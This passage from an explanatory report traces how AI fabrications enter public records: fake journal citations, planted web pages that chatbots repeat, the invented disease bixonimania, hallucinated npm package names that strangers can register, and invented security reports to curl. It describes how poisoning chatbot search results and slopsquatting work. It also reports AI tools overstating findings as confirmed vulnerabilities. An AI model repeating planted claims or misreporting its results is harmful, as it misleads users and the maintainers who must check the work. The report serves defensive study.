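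Once a paper with false references is in print, the journal may correct it, retract it or do nothing. A dental journal took about two months to correct a garbled reference after the computer scientist named in it reported the error. In July 2026, the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain nine months after publishing it. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that most of the commentary's dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The commentary's authors said they had given Microsoft's Copilot a list of PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify biomedical papers, and asked it to turn them into formatted references. The list may have been correct. An ordinary program that looks up each number would have produced the references without inventing any.

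The editors of the Journal of Further and Higher Education made the same mistake in May 2026, when they published an editorial on academic freedom that credited real scholars with articles they had not written. Taylor & Francis retracted it after the editors could not explain the references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

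None of these penalties involves telling the people whose names were used or removing the entries that an index has already created. The editor of Disability Studies Quarterly did write to scholars credited in a hallucinated citation, which was unusual enough that Retraction Watch reported it in *Above and beyond* (2026). Complaining doesn't always get a fake reference removed. A November 2025 paper in a Springer Nature journal cited a non-existent Nature article attributed to one of Retraction Watch's founders, and the reference was still there a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

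## Invented claims that return through chatbots and AI-written text

A fabrication can reach people who never open the record that holds it, because chatbots draw on wikis, preprints and news sites to answer questions. Some of those people write articles and papers, and the claim may return through these. Researchers have studied this mainly by planting fabrications and running simulations. Hardly any of this evidence concerns AI agents acting alone, because people posted the text or ran the models in every case except Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that a language model writes.

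### Training and live search

A record can reach a chatbot in two ways. The slower is through training, which uses text largely copied from the web months or years earlier. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) reports that Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the training data for GPT-3, a 2020 model. That was 3% of the training mix after the developers gave some sources extra weight. Companies now tend to keep such figures secret.

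The faster way is live search. The model writes a search query, ordinary software runs it and adds text from some of the results to the model's input, and the model answers from that text. This means the model can repeat a claim that first appeared after it was trained.

| | Training | Live search |
|---|---|---|
| When a false entry can first affect answers | When the company releases a model trained on it, often months later | As soon as a search engine lists the page |
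| Entries most likely to get through | Those that last a long time or that other sites copy | New ones on subjects with few other pages |
| What a correction changes | Nothing until the company updates the model, unless a search turns up the correction | Later answers, once the search engine has read the page again |

Quick removal works well for keeping fabrications out of training data. If a crawler saved each page once every 30 days, an entry that lasted one day would have about a 1 in 30 chance of being archived. Quick removal is less effective at keeping fabrications out of live search results. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, found that search engines listed their new pages on an established site within two days. On Wikipedia, 8% of the hoaxes written by people that editors eventually caught were still unflagged a day after patrol.

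Search engines are not supposed to list a new Wikipedia article until a patroller has reviewed it, but this rule does not cover false sentences added to older articles that are already listed. Any chatbot that opens such an article before a volunteer reverts the edit will retrieve the false sentence.

### How often one planted page gets through

Guerra and colleagues tested the live-search route with 56 invented claims on subjects about which the web had almost no information, known as data voids. For each claim, they published a web page of 700 to 1,000 words written by ChatGPT. One claim, attributed to an invented "Prof. Benji Nato", was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

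The planted content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the answers. When chatbots cited or used the content, they added a warning only 26.8% of the time. Asking sceptically or using a different chatbot made little difference, although the study was too small to rule out modest effects.

The page's location mattered much more. The researchers put 20 pages on a website more than six years old, 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google, and 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to find on their own. The success rate for the first two groups together was 42.3%. Given the overall rate of 31%, this implies that none of the 15 unsubmitted pages appeared in any answer. A false entry on Wikipedia might well succeed more often, because Wikipedia is better established than any of these sites, but Guerra and colleagues did not test a wiki.

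They also looked at which pages ChatGPT retrieved when it answered unrelated questions. Pages with accurate technical terms had more than twice the odds of retrieval, as did pages with statistics, and pages with inline citations had odds about a third higher. These are correlations, but a fabricated encyclopaedia article would usually have all three features, and a language model can supply them in seconds.

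Every question contained the invented term or claim, so the 31% applies to people who had already heard of it and wanted to know more. Someone who asked a general question about aircraft paint would be much less likely to read about Prof. Nato. The figure also includes answers that repeated a claim but warned against it.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, ran a looser version of this test two years earlier with an eye condition she and her team made up. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said she wanted to show her students how web text ends up in a chatbot's answers. She also invented a university and a researcher because she expected AI systems to treat both as credible sources.

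| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | A blog post on Medium uses the word "bixonimania" for the first time |
| April 2024 | Chatbots describe the condition as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint appears |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | A journal article mentions the condition |
| 30 March 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature reports the experiment |
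| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

The team left plenty of clues that bixonimania was invented. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial in which blue light turned the eyelids of 50 "made-up individuals" pink. It thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for "its work in advanced trickery". A specialist might also have noticed that its "blue" light had wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, the range from green to red, and that it sorted people into skin types Q and Z on a scale that goes from I to VI. Its reference list includes an article on managing bixonimania dated 2023, a year before the team coined the word.

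In April 2024, chatbots described bixonimania, a disease scientists had invented, as real. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on Nature's report, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms fitted it. Some of the answers were to questions that named the condition, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

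Chatbots were less likely to mention bixonimania to people who only described their symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström found that they first suggested allergies and conjunctivitis, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

She had set out to demonstrate the training route through Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive of web pages many AI companies use. The dates suggest that the early answers came from live search instead. The chatbots were describing the condition within about six weeks of the first blog post, which is very little time to collect the text, train a model on it and release the model. In April the first preprint had been online for five days at most and the second did not exist, so the blog posts alone may have been enough for some answers. Only the companies' search logs could confirm this. Later answers could have come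 from either route.

The condition then appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, in a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024). One sentence of the discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the problem, linked to blue light. The same sentence adds that research on the mechanism is under way, whereas the second preprint says only that such research "is warranted".

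Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made chatbots treat the condition as more real. That is plausible, since a search would now find a journal article as well as preprints, but she doesn't describe comparing chatbot answers from before and after the citation. It is also unclear how Banchhor and colleagues came across bixonimania. If a chatbot suggested it to them, the claim had gone from the web to a chatbot and back into print, but they could equally have found the preprint with an ordinary search.

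Cureus retracted the article after 16 months. The preprint credited to the imaginary Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) stayed up for 23 months, until the server withdrew it three days after Nature's report. Its page now has "Withdrawn" in front of the title and a statement that the content was fabricated. Several chatbots began giving correct answers after the publicity, and Wikipedia now has an article that describes bixonimania as fake.

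These labelled pages are probably more useful to a chatbot than a complete deletion would have been. After a complete deletion, a search for the word would have found only whatever copies remained, and the data void would have reopened.

### Models that write from one another's articles

Chatbots' answers and AI-written articles also become source material for other models. Liu (2026) simulated this in *When Generated Information Returns* by giving models text to write from, without a search engine, human readers or new training.

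Liu changed one detail in each of 12 facts to make a false version. For instance, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington on 28 September 2015, and the false version moved it to Houston. Four models (Kimi-K2.6 and the Flash versions of Qwen3.8, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1) each wrote about every fact over five rounds, producing two articles per round. Liu told them to write a short article for a general audience from 12 supplied items. Six items contained the false version, two contained the true one and two gave shared background.

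From the third round onwards, the other two items differed between the conditions. In the recirculation condition, they were the two articles the same model had written in the previous round. In the comparison condition, they were outside items of the same length, three-quarters of which stated the false version. A language model then labelled the articles from the last round, 96 in each condition.

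| Articles in the last round, out of 96 | With outside items | With the model's own articles | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.3 (2.1 to 13.5) |
| Contained it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.2 (−4.2 to 11.5) |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 | −8.3 (−22.9 to 6.3) |
| Explicitly rejected it | 15 | 18 | +3.1 (−3.1 to 10.4) |
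| Adopted the true version | 25 | 22 | −3.1 (−9.4 to 3.1) |

The false claim became more common even as fewer articles endorsed it, because the models often turned a statement into a report of what others say. With the models' own articles in the mix, all eight final articles about the briefing mentioned Houston without rejecting it, compared with six of eight in the other condition, while the number that endorsed Houston fell from two to none. One article stated that "most community posts place the event in Houston" and that others put it in Washington. A fact-checker looking for false assertions might pass that sentence because it takes no side, but the next writer can still take the event and the wrong city from it.

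The rise in complete false claims is the only difference in the table whose interval excludes zero. The fall in endorsement could be chance, although a second labelling model also found a fall, from 19 articles to 9. Kimi produced six of the seven additional articles with a false claim, and GLM and DeepSeek produced none of the seven. The steady supply of false items accounted for most of the articles with the false claim. Half of the supplied items stated it, so it appeared in 85 of 96 articles even without recirculation.

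Liu then tested whether editing the earlier articles would help. When an article reported the false detail without endorsing or rejecting it, a model replaced the detail with vague wording of the same length. For example, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". GLM and DeepSeek wrote the next round from both the original and the edited articles.

The edits made almost no difference. Across the 12 facts, 35 of 48 new articles repeated the false claim without rejecting it when the detail was left in, and 36 did when it was removed. In a repeat run, the count was 36 in both conditions. Houston reappeared in the next article about the briefing because it was still in other items in the input. One partial exception was a misquotation from a separate set of three facts, which GLM stopped repeating after the edit in both runs. The averages also include histories in which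 no edit was possible, which would dilute any effect.

This suggests that removing a claim from one wiki page will do little if five other pages still state it. However, a real search engine would make a different selection from Liu's 12 items, and on most subjects true accounts outnumber false ones.

### Grokipedia

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, which Musk presented as an alternative to Wikipedia, a site he described as politically biased. xAI's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and chooses their citations. Readers can suggest corrections for review but can't edit pages, so Grokipedia is not a community-maintained record. It is relevant here because it took text from Wikipedia and because chatbots cite it.

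Mehdizadeh and colleagues summarise a study by Mohammadi and Yasseri in which about a third of Grokipedia's entries closely resembled Wikipedia's. The other two-thirds were substantially rewritten, and were longer with fewer references per word. If Grok copied a Wikipedia article that contained an error, the error could still be in Grokipedia after Wikipedia's editors had fixed the original, though nobody seems to have counted such errors.

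Mehdizadeh and colleagues matched 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts in September 2026 and sorted nearly 600,000 citations by type. Grokipedia cited proportionally less academic work and journalism, and more user-generated content and publications from think tanks and other non-profits. The number of citations in a Grokipedia article rose steadily with its length, whereas Wikipedia's varied more.

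An earlier study by Triedman and Mantzarlis found more citations in Grokipedia to sources that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally unreliable". But it also found more academic and government sites among the 100 that Grokipedia cited most, which seems to contradict the newer result. The two studies counted different things, since one classified popular websites and the other classified each citation, and Grokipedia had changed in between. Neither study measured an error rate, because a blog can be right and a good journal may not support the claim it is cited for.

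Musk's aim for Grokipedia was to correct bias. When Vlahos and colleagues had language models score biographies of politicians, the scores indicated more ideological bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. However, the models may have learned their idea of neutrality from Wikipedia.

Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, began with the Grokipedia articles about himself. He found many errors, but he also found that AI is good at finding details from obscure parts of the internet, and he thought Wikipedia could learn from this. These details are also hard to check because their sources are obscure.

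Grokipedia's correction process failed for months in 2026. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (2026) drew attention to an investigation by the legal news site Lawfare. According to the passage Masnick and Moody quote in *grokipedia*, Lawfare's writers suggested adding that SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had gone public on 12 June. The suggestion stayed "in review", as did other users' requests for the same change, some dating from 13 June. *Grokipedia Маска тихо сломалась* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about 13,000 suggested edits were waiting by August.

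Updates have since resumed, and Монахова reports in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that Grok has reviewed the pages on Barack Obama and Musk. While updates were paused, readers could report false claims but not remove them. Wikipedia also has long backlogs, but readers can usually delete a false sentence there at once.

Chatbots cite Grokipedia, though far less often than Wikipedia. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that Ahrefs, a company that sells data on search rankings, counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. The count doesn't measure how many of the cited claims were wrong, or how often a chatbot used Grokipedia because it had found nothing else.

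Grokipedia may also be influencing Wikipedia. Leung and Strumpf studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that those with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more views and more human edits. The increase in editing was larger where the two articles differed more. The extra attention may have brought more editors to the page, or editors may have added facts they had seen in Grokipedia, in which case they could have copied some of Grok's mistakes too.

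### Measured and inferred links

To complete a full loop, a fabrication has to pass from a record into a chatbot, from the chatbot into somebody's writing, and from there back into a record. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence | What remains inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A planted page reaches a chatbot through live search | Measured, in 31% of answers about invented subjects | The rate for a false entry on Wikipedia |
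| A false entry reaches a chatbot through training | Wikipedia's share of GPT-3's training data is known | Whether a model learned any particular fabrication this way |
| AI-written text passes a false claim to other models | Measured in a simulation with 12 facts | The size of the effect on the open web |
| A fabrication enters a published paper | Documented for bixonimania | Whether a chatbot suggested it to the authors |
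| Grokipedia reaches chatbots | Ahrefs counted the citations | How many carry a false claim |
| AI-drafted text enters Wikipedia and papers | Measured by Wiki Education and by Zhao and colleagues | Whether the models took the false parts from an earlier record or made them up |

Nobody appears to have traced a single AI fabrication from AI output into public records and back into AI output. The closest case is the non-existent article attributed to Ben Williamson. Papers cited it, Google Scholar listed it and ChatGPT then described it as real, but a person may have created the reference by mistake.

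The training step would be the easiest to test. Researchers could switch off a chatbot's web search and ask it about deleted Wikipedia hoaxes that no newspaper covered. If it described the popcorn entrepreneur Steve Moertel as a real person and repeated the hoax's invented details, those details could only have come from the old article or a copy of it.

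## Invented packages and false vulnerability reports in software registries

Unlike an invented paper, an invented software package can become real. When a chatbot recommends a package that doesn't exist, a stranger can register the name on npm or PyPI and choose what the package contains. Language models also invent security flaws, and people have sent AI-written reports of them to the maintainers of widely used software.

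Most of the evidence on invented packages comes from researchers who prompted models in bulk. In most of the false security reports, AI drafted the text and a person submitted it. Only two of the cases below involve AI systems acting on their own. In one, agents seem to have tried to run an invented package, and in the other, an automated scanner reported flaws to a project that had asked for its help.

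### How often older models invented packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 language models on Python and JavaScript programming tasks and collected 576,000 code samples. They presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. About half of the tasks were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

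The researchers took package names from any installation commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages the original task needed. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from complete lists of the packages on PyPI and npm.

Of the 2.23 million package names that the models recommended, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

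Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led a model to invent a package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Many invented names are therefore the model's most likely answer to the prompt, which may be why restricting the models to their most likely words didn't reduce the rate of invented names. But only 19% of the names came from more than one model.

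### Rates in 2026

Those models are now more than two years old. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 on the same tasks in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named in their code did not exist, and 2.2–3.4% of their answers named at least one such package. DeepSeek, the only open model of the five, was no worse than the others.

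Churilov concludes that the best models of 2026 invent package names about as often as the commercial models of 2024 did. The comparison is inexact because Churilov took names only from installation commands and from lines of code that load a package, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list packages, which may have drawn out more inventions. The newer models may also have seen the tasks during training, since the researchers had published them, and this would lower their measured rates.

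The first versions of Churilov's study gave rates of 4.6–6.1%. In November 2026, Churilov checked every name again on the live registries, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and the rates fell by about a fifth. Faulty checking had made real packages look invented, as also happened with scientific references in İlter's audit. The largest group of errors came from packages that have one name in the registry and another in code, such as PyYAML, which programs load as "yaml".

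Small open models that people run on their own computers still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. Qwen-1.5b invented nearly half of its own. The average fell to 11.5% when the models could use retrieved reference material.

| Models tested | Share of recommended packages that did not exist |
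|---|---|
| Commercial models, 2024 | 5.2% |
| Open models, 2024 | 21.7% |
| Five models from four leading companies, April 2026 | 3.6–5.0% |
| Eight models, August 2026 (Python only) | 24.7% |

There seem to be no published rates of invented package names for the leading coding agents, and companies have released stronger models since Churilov's test. An agent has an advantage over a chatbot because, if it tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the registry returns an error and the agent can try something else. This works only as long as nobody has registered the name.

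Some developers are building such checks into their agents. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a system that checks each package name in a model's answer and queries the model again if it finds an invented one. But each retry uses a higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. Spracklen and colleagues found that higher temperatures led to more invented packages, so later answers could contain more of them.

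### How react-codeshift spread

One invented package name, "react-codeshift", spread to hundreds of software projects before anyone published a package under it. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, kept finding it while searching npm and later GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for commands that named unpublished packages. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, he traced the name to a single update on 17 October 2025, in which someone added 47 AI-written "skills" to a public collection.

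A skill is a text file that tells an AI agent how to do a particular job. At least two of these skills told agents to run react-codeshift with npx, a tool that downloads a package from npm and runs it immediately. The name combines parts of the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, much as some invented references combine parts of real papers. The commands also included believable file paths inside the package.

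By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, it appeared in 237 GitHub repositories (project folders). One person had copied it into more than 30 of their own, and someone had translated the instructions into Japanese. But about 100 of the 237 were forks, complete copies of a project that users can make with one click. The people who made them may never have opened the file, so the total overstates how many people chose to repeat the claim. Eriksen found no major projects among the 237.

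The invented name stayed in the skills for almost three months before Eriksen registered it. Anyone could have exposed it in that time by running the command, because npm would have returned an error saying the package didn't exist. The people who copied the files evidently didn't try this, or did and told nobody. Skills look like documentation, and if nobody follows a false instruction in documentation, it can last as long as a false sentence in a wiki.

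Eriksen published an empty package under the name react-codeshift and tracked its downloads. There were about 74 on the first day, which is normal because security scanners and sites that mirror npm fetch everything new. Downloads for other previously unpublished names he had claimed then fell to zero, but react-codeshift had another 12 over the next five days. He attributes these to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but a download count doesn't show whether an agent, a person or an automated test ran the command.

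### When a stranger registers the name

Security researchers call registering package names that AI has invented "slopsquatting". A package can run code as soon as someone installs it, usually with the same access to the computer as that person. A malicious package could copy passwords, or steal the keys a programmer uses to publish other software, which could let the attacker reach that software's users too.

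In early 2024, the researcher Bar Lanyado showed that people would install a package whose name AI models had invented. Several models had told users to install "huggingface-cli", when the correct name was "huggingface[cli]". Lanyado published a harmless package under the wrong name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months, according to *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Scanners and mirrors must account for some of the downloads, but Spracklen and colleagues note that other developers' software also came to depend on the package.

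Churilov made the best estimate so far of how often strangers register invented names. Of the 2,282 names the five models invented, strangers had registered 25 (1.1%) about six months later. One package had contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some of the owners may be researchers who, like Eriksen, wanted to stop attackers from registering the name.

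If 2.7% of a model's answers to programming questions contain an invented package, and strangers have since registered 1.1% of the invented names, then about one answer in 3,400 names a package that a stranger registered after the model invented it. This estimate assumes that strangers don't favor the names that models repeat most often. Attackers would have good reason to favor them, so the real rate could be higher. The risk to a single programmer is small, but a popular model answers millions of programming questions.

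All five models invented 104 names in common, so someone who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov had meant to keep these names private but published the list by accident on 30 April 2026, and it stayed online until November. This made it possible to test whether publishing names leads people to register them. In the main comparison, strangers registered none of 87 published names and 2 of 101 similar unpublished ones. The test could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%, so it doesn't show that publishing such lists is safe.

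The registries block some of these names. PyPI's security staff told Churilov that their rules allowed anyone to register 41 names on an earlier version of the list. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once been used to publish malware, which the registries had removed long before.

Registering an invented name also removes the easiest way to recognise it, which is to look it up. A lookup would have shown that react-codeshift did not exist before 14 January, but has found a package since then. Google Scholar sometimes creates entries for papers that nobody wrote, which causes a similar problem, but a scholar who asks for such a paper gets nothing, while a programmer who installs the package gets whatever was put there by whoever registered the name.

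### Invented flaws in curl

Software projects also receive reports of invented security flaws. The best documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and most online services. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on these reports for years. From April 2019, curl paid $500 to $10,000 to people who reported vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports.

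At the end of 2023, the scheme was working well. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg counted 415 reports, of which 64 described real vulnerabilities and 77 were informative in other ways, typically by describing ordinary bugs. The other 66% were worthless, but he could usually dismiss them quickly.

The same post describes two early reports that Stenberg believed AI had written. One claimed that details of a serious flaw had leaked before the fix was out. It mixed up facts from older flaws, and the sender said they had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The other arrived on 28 December 2023 and described a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to an area of memory than that area can hold. The report was neatly written and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw. He then questioned the sender, received answers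 containing more inventions, and closed the report that afternoon.

Later fabrications came with invented evidence. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) recounts a talk in which Stenberg described a May 2025 report about HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. The report included a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it crashes. The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said that he "wasted far too much time" on the report.

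By July 2025, about 20% of the year's security reports to curl were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", and only about 5% had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, which at those rates would have taken 12 to 96 hours of the team's time. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

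### Why curl stopped paying

Stenberg tried milder measures first. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the sender had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Publicly shaming them helped a little.

curl ended its rewards on 31 January 2026. They had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost more than $100,000, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Stenberg gave three reasons for stopping: AI slop, worse reports from people, and reporters who argued at length that a finding was critical but wouldn't help to fix it. The share of reports that the team confirmed had dropped from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. He hoped that without money there would be less reason to submit "made up lies".

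Rewards may explain part of the problem, but probably not all of it. According to HackerOne's figures, comparable projects that also paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no real increase in reports over the previous year. A developer in the audience at Stenberg's talk said their project had never offered a reward, yet its reports had risen by 600%.

After curl ended the rewards, Stenberg wrote in his newsletter, *Daniel's week* for 12 February 2026, that fewer reports were arriving but some were still slop. curl had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and the move alone may have put some people off. The team soon regretted it, and in *curl security moves again* (2026) Stenberg announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without payment.

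### How a flaw gets a CVE number

The public catalogue of software flaws is called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). It gives each flaw a number, such as CVE-2023-38545 for a serious one in curl, so that people know they are discussing the same one. Several hundred organisations may issue numbers, most of them only for their own products. The curl project has been one of them since 2024, so its team decides whether a reported flaw in curl gets a number.

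*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl team checks a vulnerability report before publishing a CVE record. The report is private at first. Team members study the claim, question the sender and run any code meant to trigger the flaw, which can take from a few hours to several days. They dismiss most reports at this point. For the few they confirm, they agree on how serious the flaw is and write a fix. The invented reports about curl therefore took up a lot of the team's time but did not become CVE records.

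A false CVE record is more likely when the organisation that issues the CVE number doesn't maintain the software. Many small projects can't issue their own numbers, so they rely on a body that covers thousands of programs and can't test every claim. Nobody seems to have counted the CVE records that describe flaws invented by AI.

Anyone who believes a vulnerability record is false must first complain to the organisation that issued it, and can then appeal to the bodies that oversee that organisation. If the issuer agrees that there is no flaw, it marks the record as rejected. If the two sides can't agree, the record may get a "disputed" label. In both cases the record's number stays in the catalogue and can't be reused for another flaw.

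curl had a dispute of this kind in 2023, over a record numbered CVE-2020-19909. It concerned a bug that curl's developers had fixed in 2019, in a setting for how long the program waits before trying a failed transfer again. The US government's National Vulnerability Database first gave it a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. After Stenberg objected, the database cut the score to 3.3, and the record got a "disputed" label. The bug was real, so this was an exaggeration and not a fabrication, but curl's own developers still couldn't get the record withdrawn.

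A wholly invented flaw could be just as hard to remove. Anyone who disputes it has to show that no input could trigger the flaw, which is much harder than showing that one input does. Other databases and commercial security scanners copy CVE records, and correcting the original doesn't correct the copies, as with a false claim that has spread from Wikipedia to other sites. A customer whose scanner reports a critical flaw may insist on a fix before anyone has settled the dispute.

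### Real flaws found with AI

AI has also helped people find many real flaws in curl. In May 2025, Stenberg said that the project had not yet received any valid reports made with AI's help. By December, AI tools had found all three of the vulnerabilities that curl was preparing to announce, according to *Daniel's week* for 13 December 2025. Two of that week's six reports were "clearly just AI slop".

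The reports improved sharply in March 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15–16%, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. Ruby was among them, although its reports had been flat a few months earlier.

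| Period | Reports to curl | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to the end of 2023 | 415 in total | 15% |
| 2025 | About 2 to 4 a week | Under 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| November 2026, Anthropic's scanner only | 45 in one email | 11% |

Ending the rewards may have driven away some people who submitted whatever a chatbot told them, but it can't explain why so many more good reports arrived. Better models are the more likely reason. They may also account for much of the drop in slop, since careless people submit fewer made-up vulnerabilities when they use better tools.

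By October, Stenberg was telling people who urged him to ignore AI reports that doing so would leave curl's users exposed to real flaws. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that invented reports had been "practically gone" since spring, and that AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of recent reports. These recent reports were far too long but often included working code that triggered the problem. The curl release that month fixed one flaw of high severity, which is rare for curl, and 21 less severe ones, as Stenberg's blog had announced the week before.

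The curl team's workload is now heavier than it was when many of the reports were invented. About 10 new reports arrived each day in one week of October 2026, according to *Daniel's week* for 24 October. A valid report takes longer to handle than an invented one, because someone has to establish exactly what the flaw allows and then fix it. Because of the volume of reports, Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them.

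AI tools still overstate what they find. In May 2026, someone scanned curl with Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because it was so good at finding flaws. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three described limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned. The same post credits other AI tools with 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months.

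Anthropic also runs a service that scans important free software automatically, and curl signed up for it in October. On 5 November it sent an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the team made of them:

| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

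Of the 45 findings, 41 pointed to something that needed fixing, a remarkable result for code that people have been checking for almost 30 years. But the scanner was wrong to call most of them vulnerabilities. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities was low partly because the team had become stricter about what counts as one. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. In the one completely wrong finding, the scanner recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the flaw it warned about.

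### What running the code can show

Most fabrications about software can be tested more directly than false claims about history. A programmer can search curl's code for the function named in a vulnerability report, or run the demonstration to see whether the program crashes. Anyone who repeats either test will get the same result, without needing library research or a specialist. By contrast, an editor who doubted one of Zhemao's articles about the Kashin silver mine had to find people who could read Russian sources.

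About 200 automated jobs test each proposed change to curl's code, and nobody on the team needs to look at a change until it passes. Stenberg credited these jobs with keeping curl from getting the large volume of bad AI-written code that other projects had complained about. Vulnerability reports had no such filter, so each one went to a person. Curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still promises every sender a human reply, and an explanation if the team rejects the report.

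Checking a report can cost far more than writing it. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000 in staff time.

Running the demonstration code doesn't always settle whether a report is valid, either. A crash shows that the program has a bug, but someone still has to judge whether an attacker could exploit it, and the AI tools most often got this judgment wrong. If nothing happens, the flaw may be invented, or it may appear only on a different kind of computer. The team has to run the test itself because output pasted into a report can be fabricated, as the fake debugger session showed.

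Installing a package to check whether it is invented is dangerous, because the installation may run whatever code a stranger put in it. Looking up the name is safer, but shows only that a package with that name exists. The programmer also needs to know who published it and whether it is the package the instructions meant. A signed record of how the package was built can help identify the publisher.

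## Which defences work, and what provenance can prove

Provenance means a record of where something came from, and there are three kinds. An authorship record shows who or what made an entry. A source record shows which passage of which source supports a claim. A build record, which can be signed, shows which code and build process produced a file.

Authorship records matter most for AI agents, which can edit without anyone watching. Source records apply equally to agents and to people who post AI-drafted text. Another defence is to hold edits for review before readers see them. The best evidence on it comes from edits that people made before language models were in common use.

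### One false entry, fully signed

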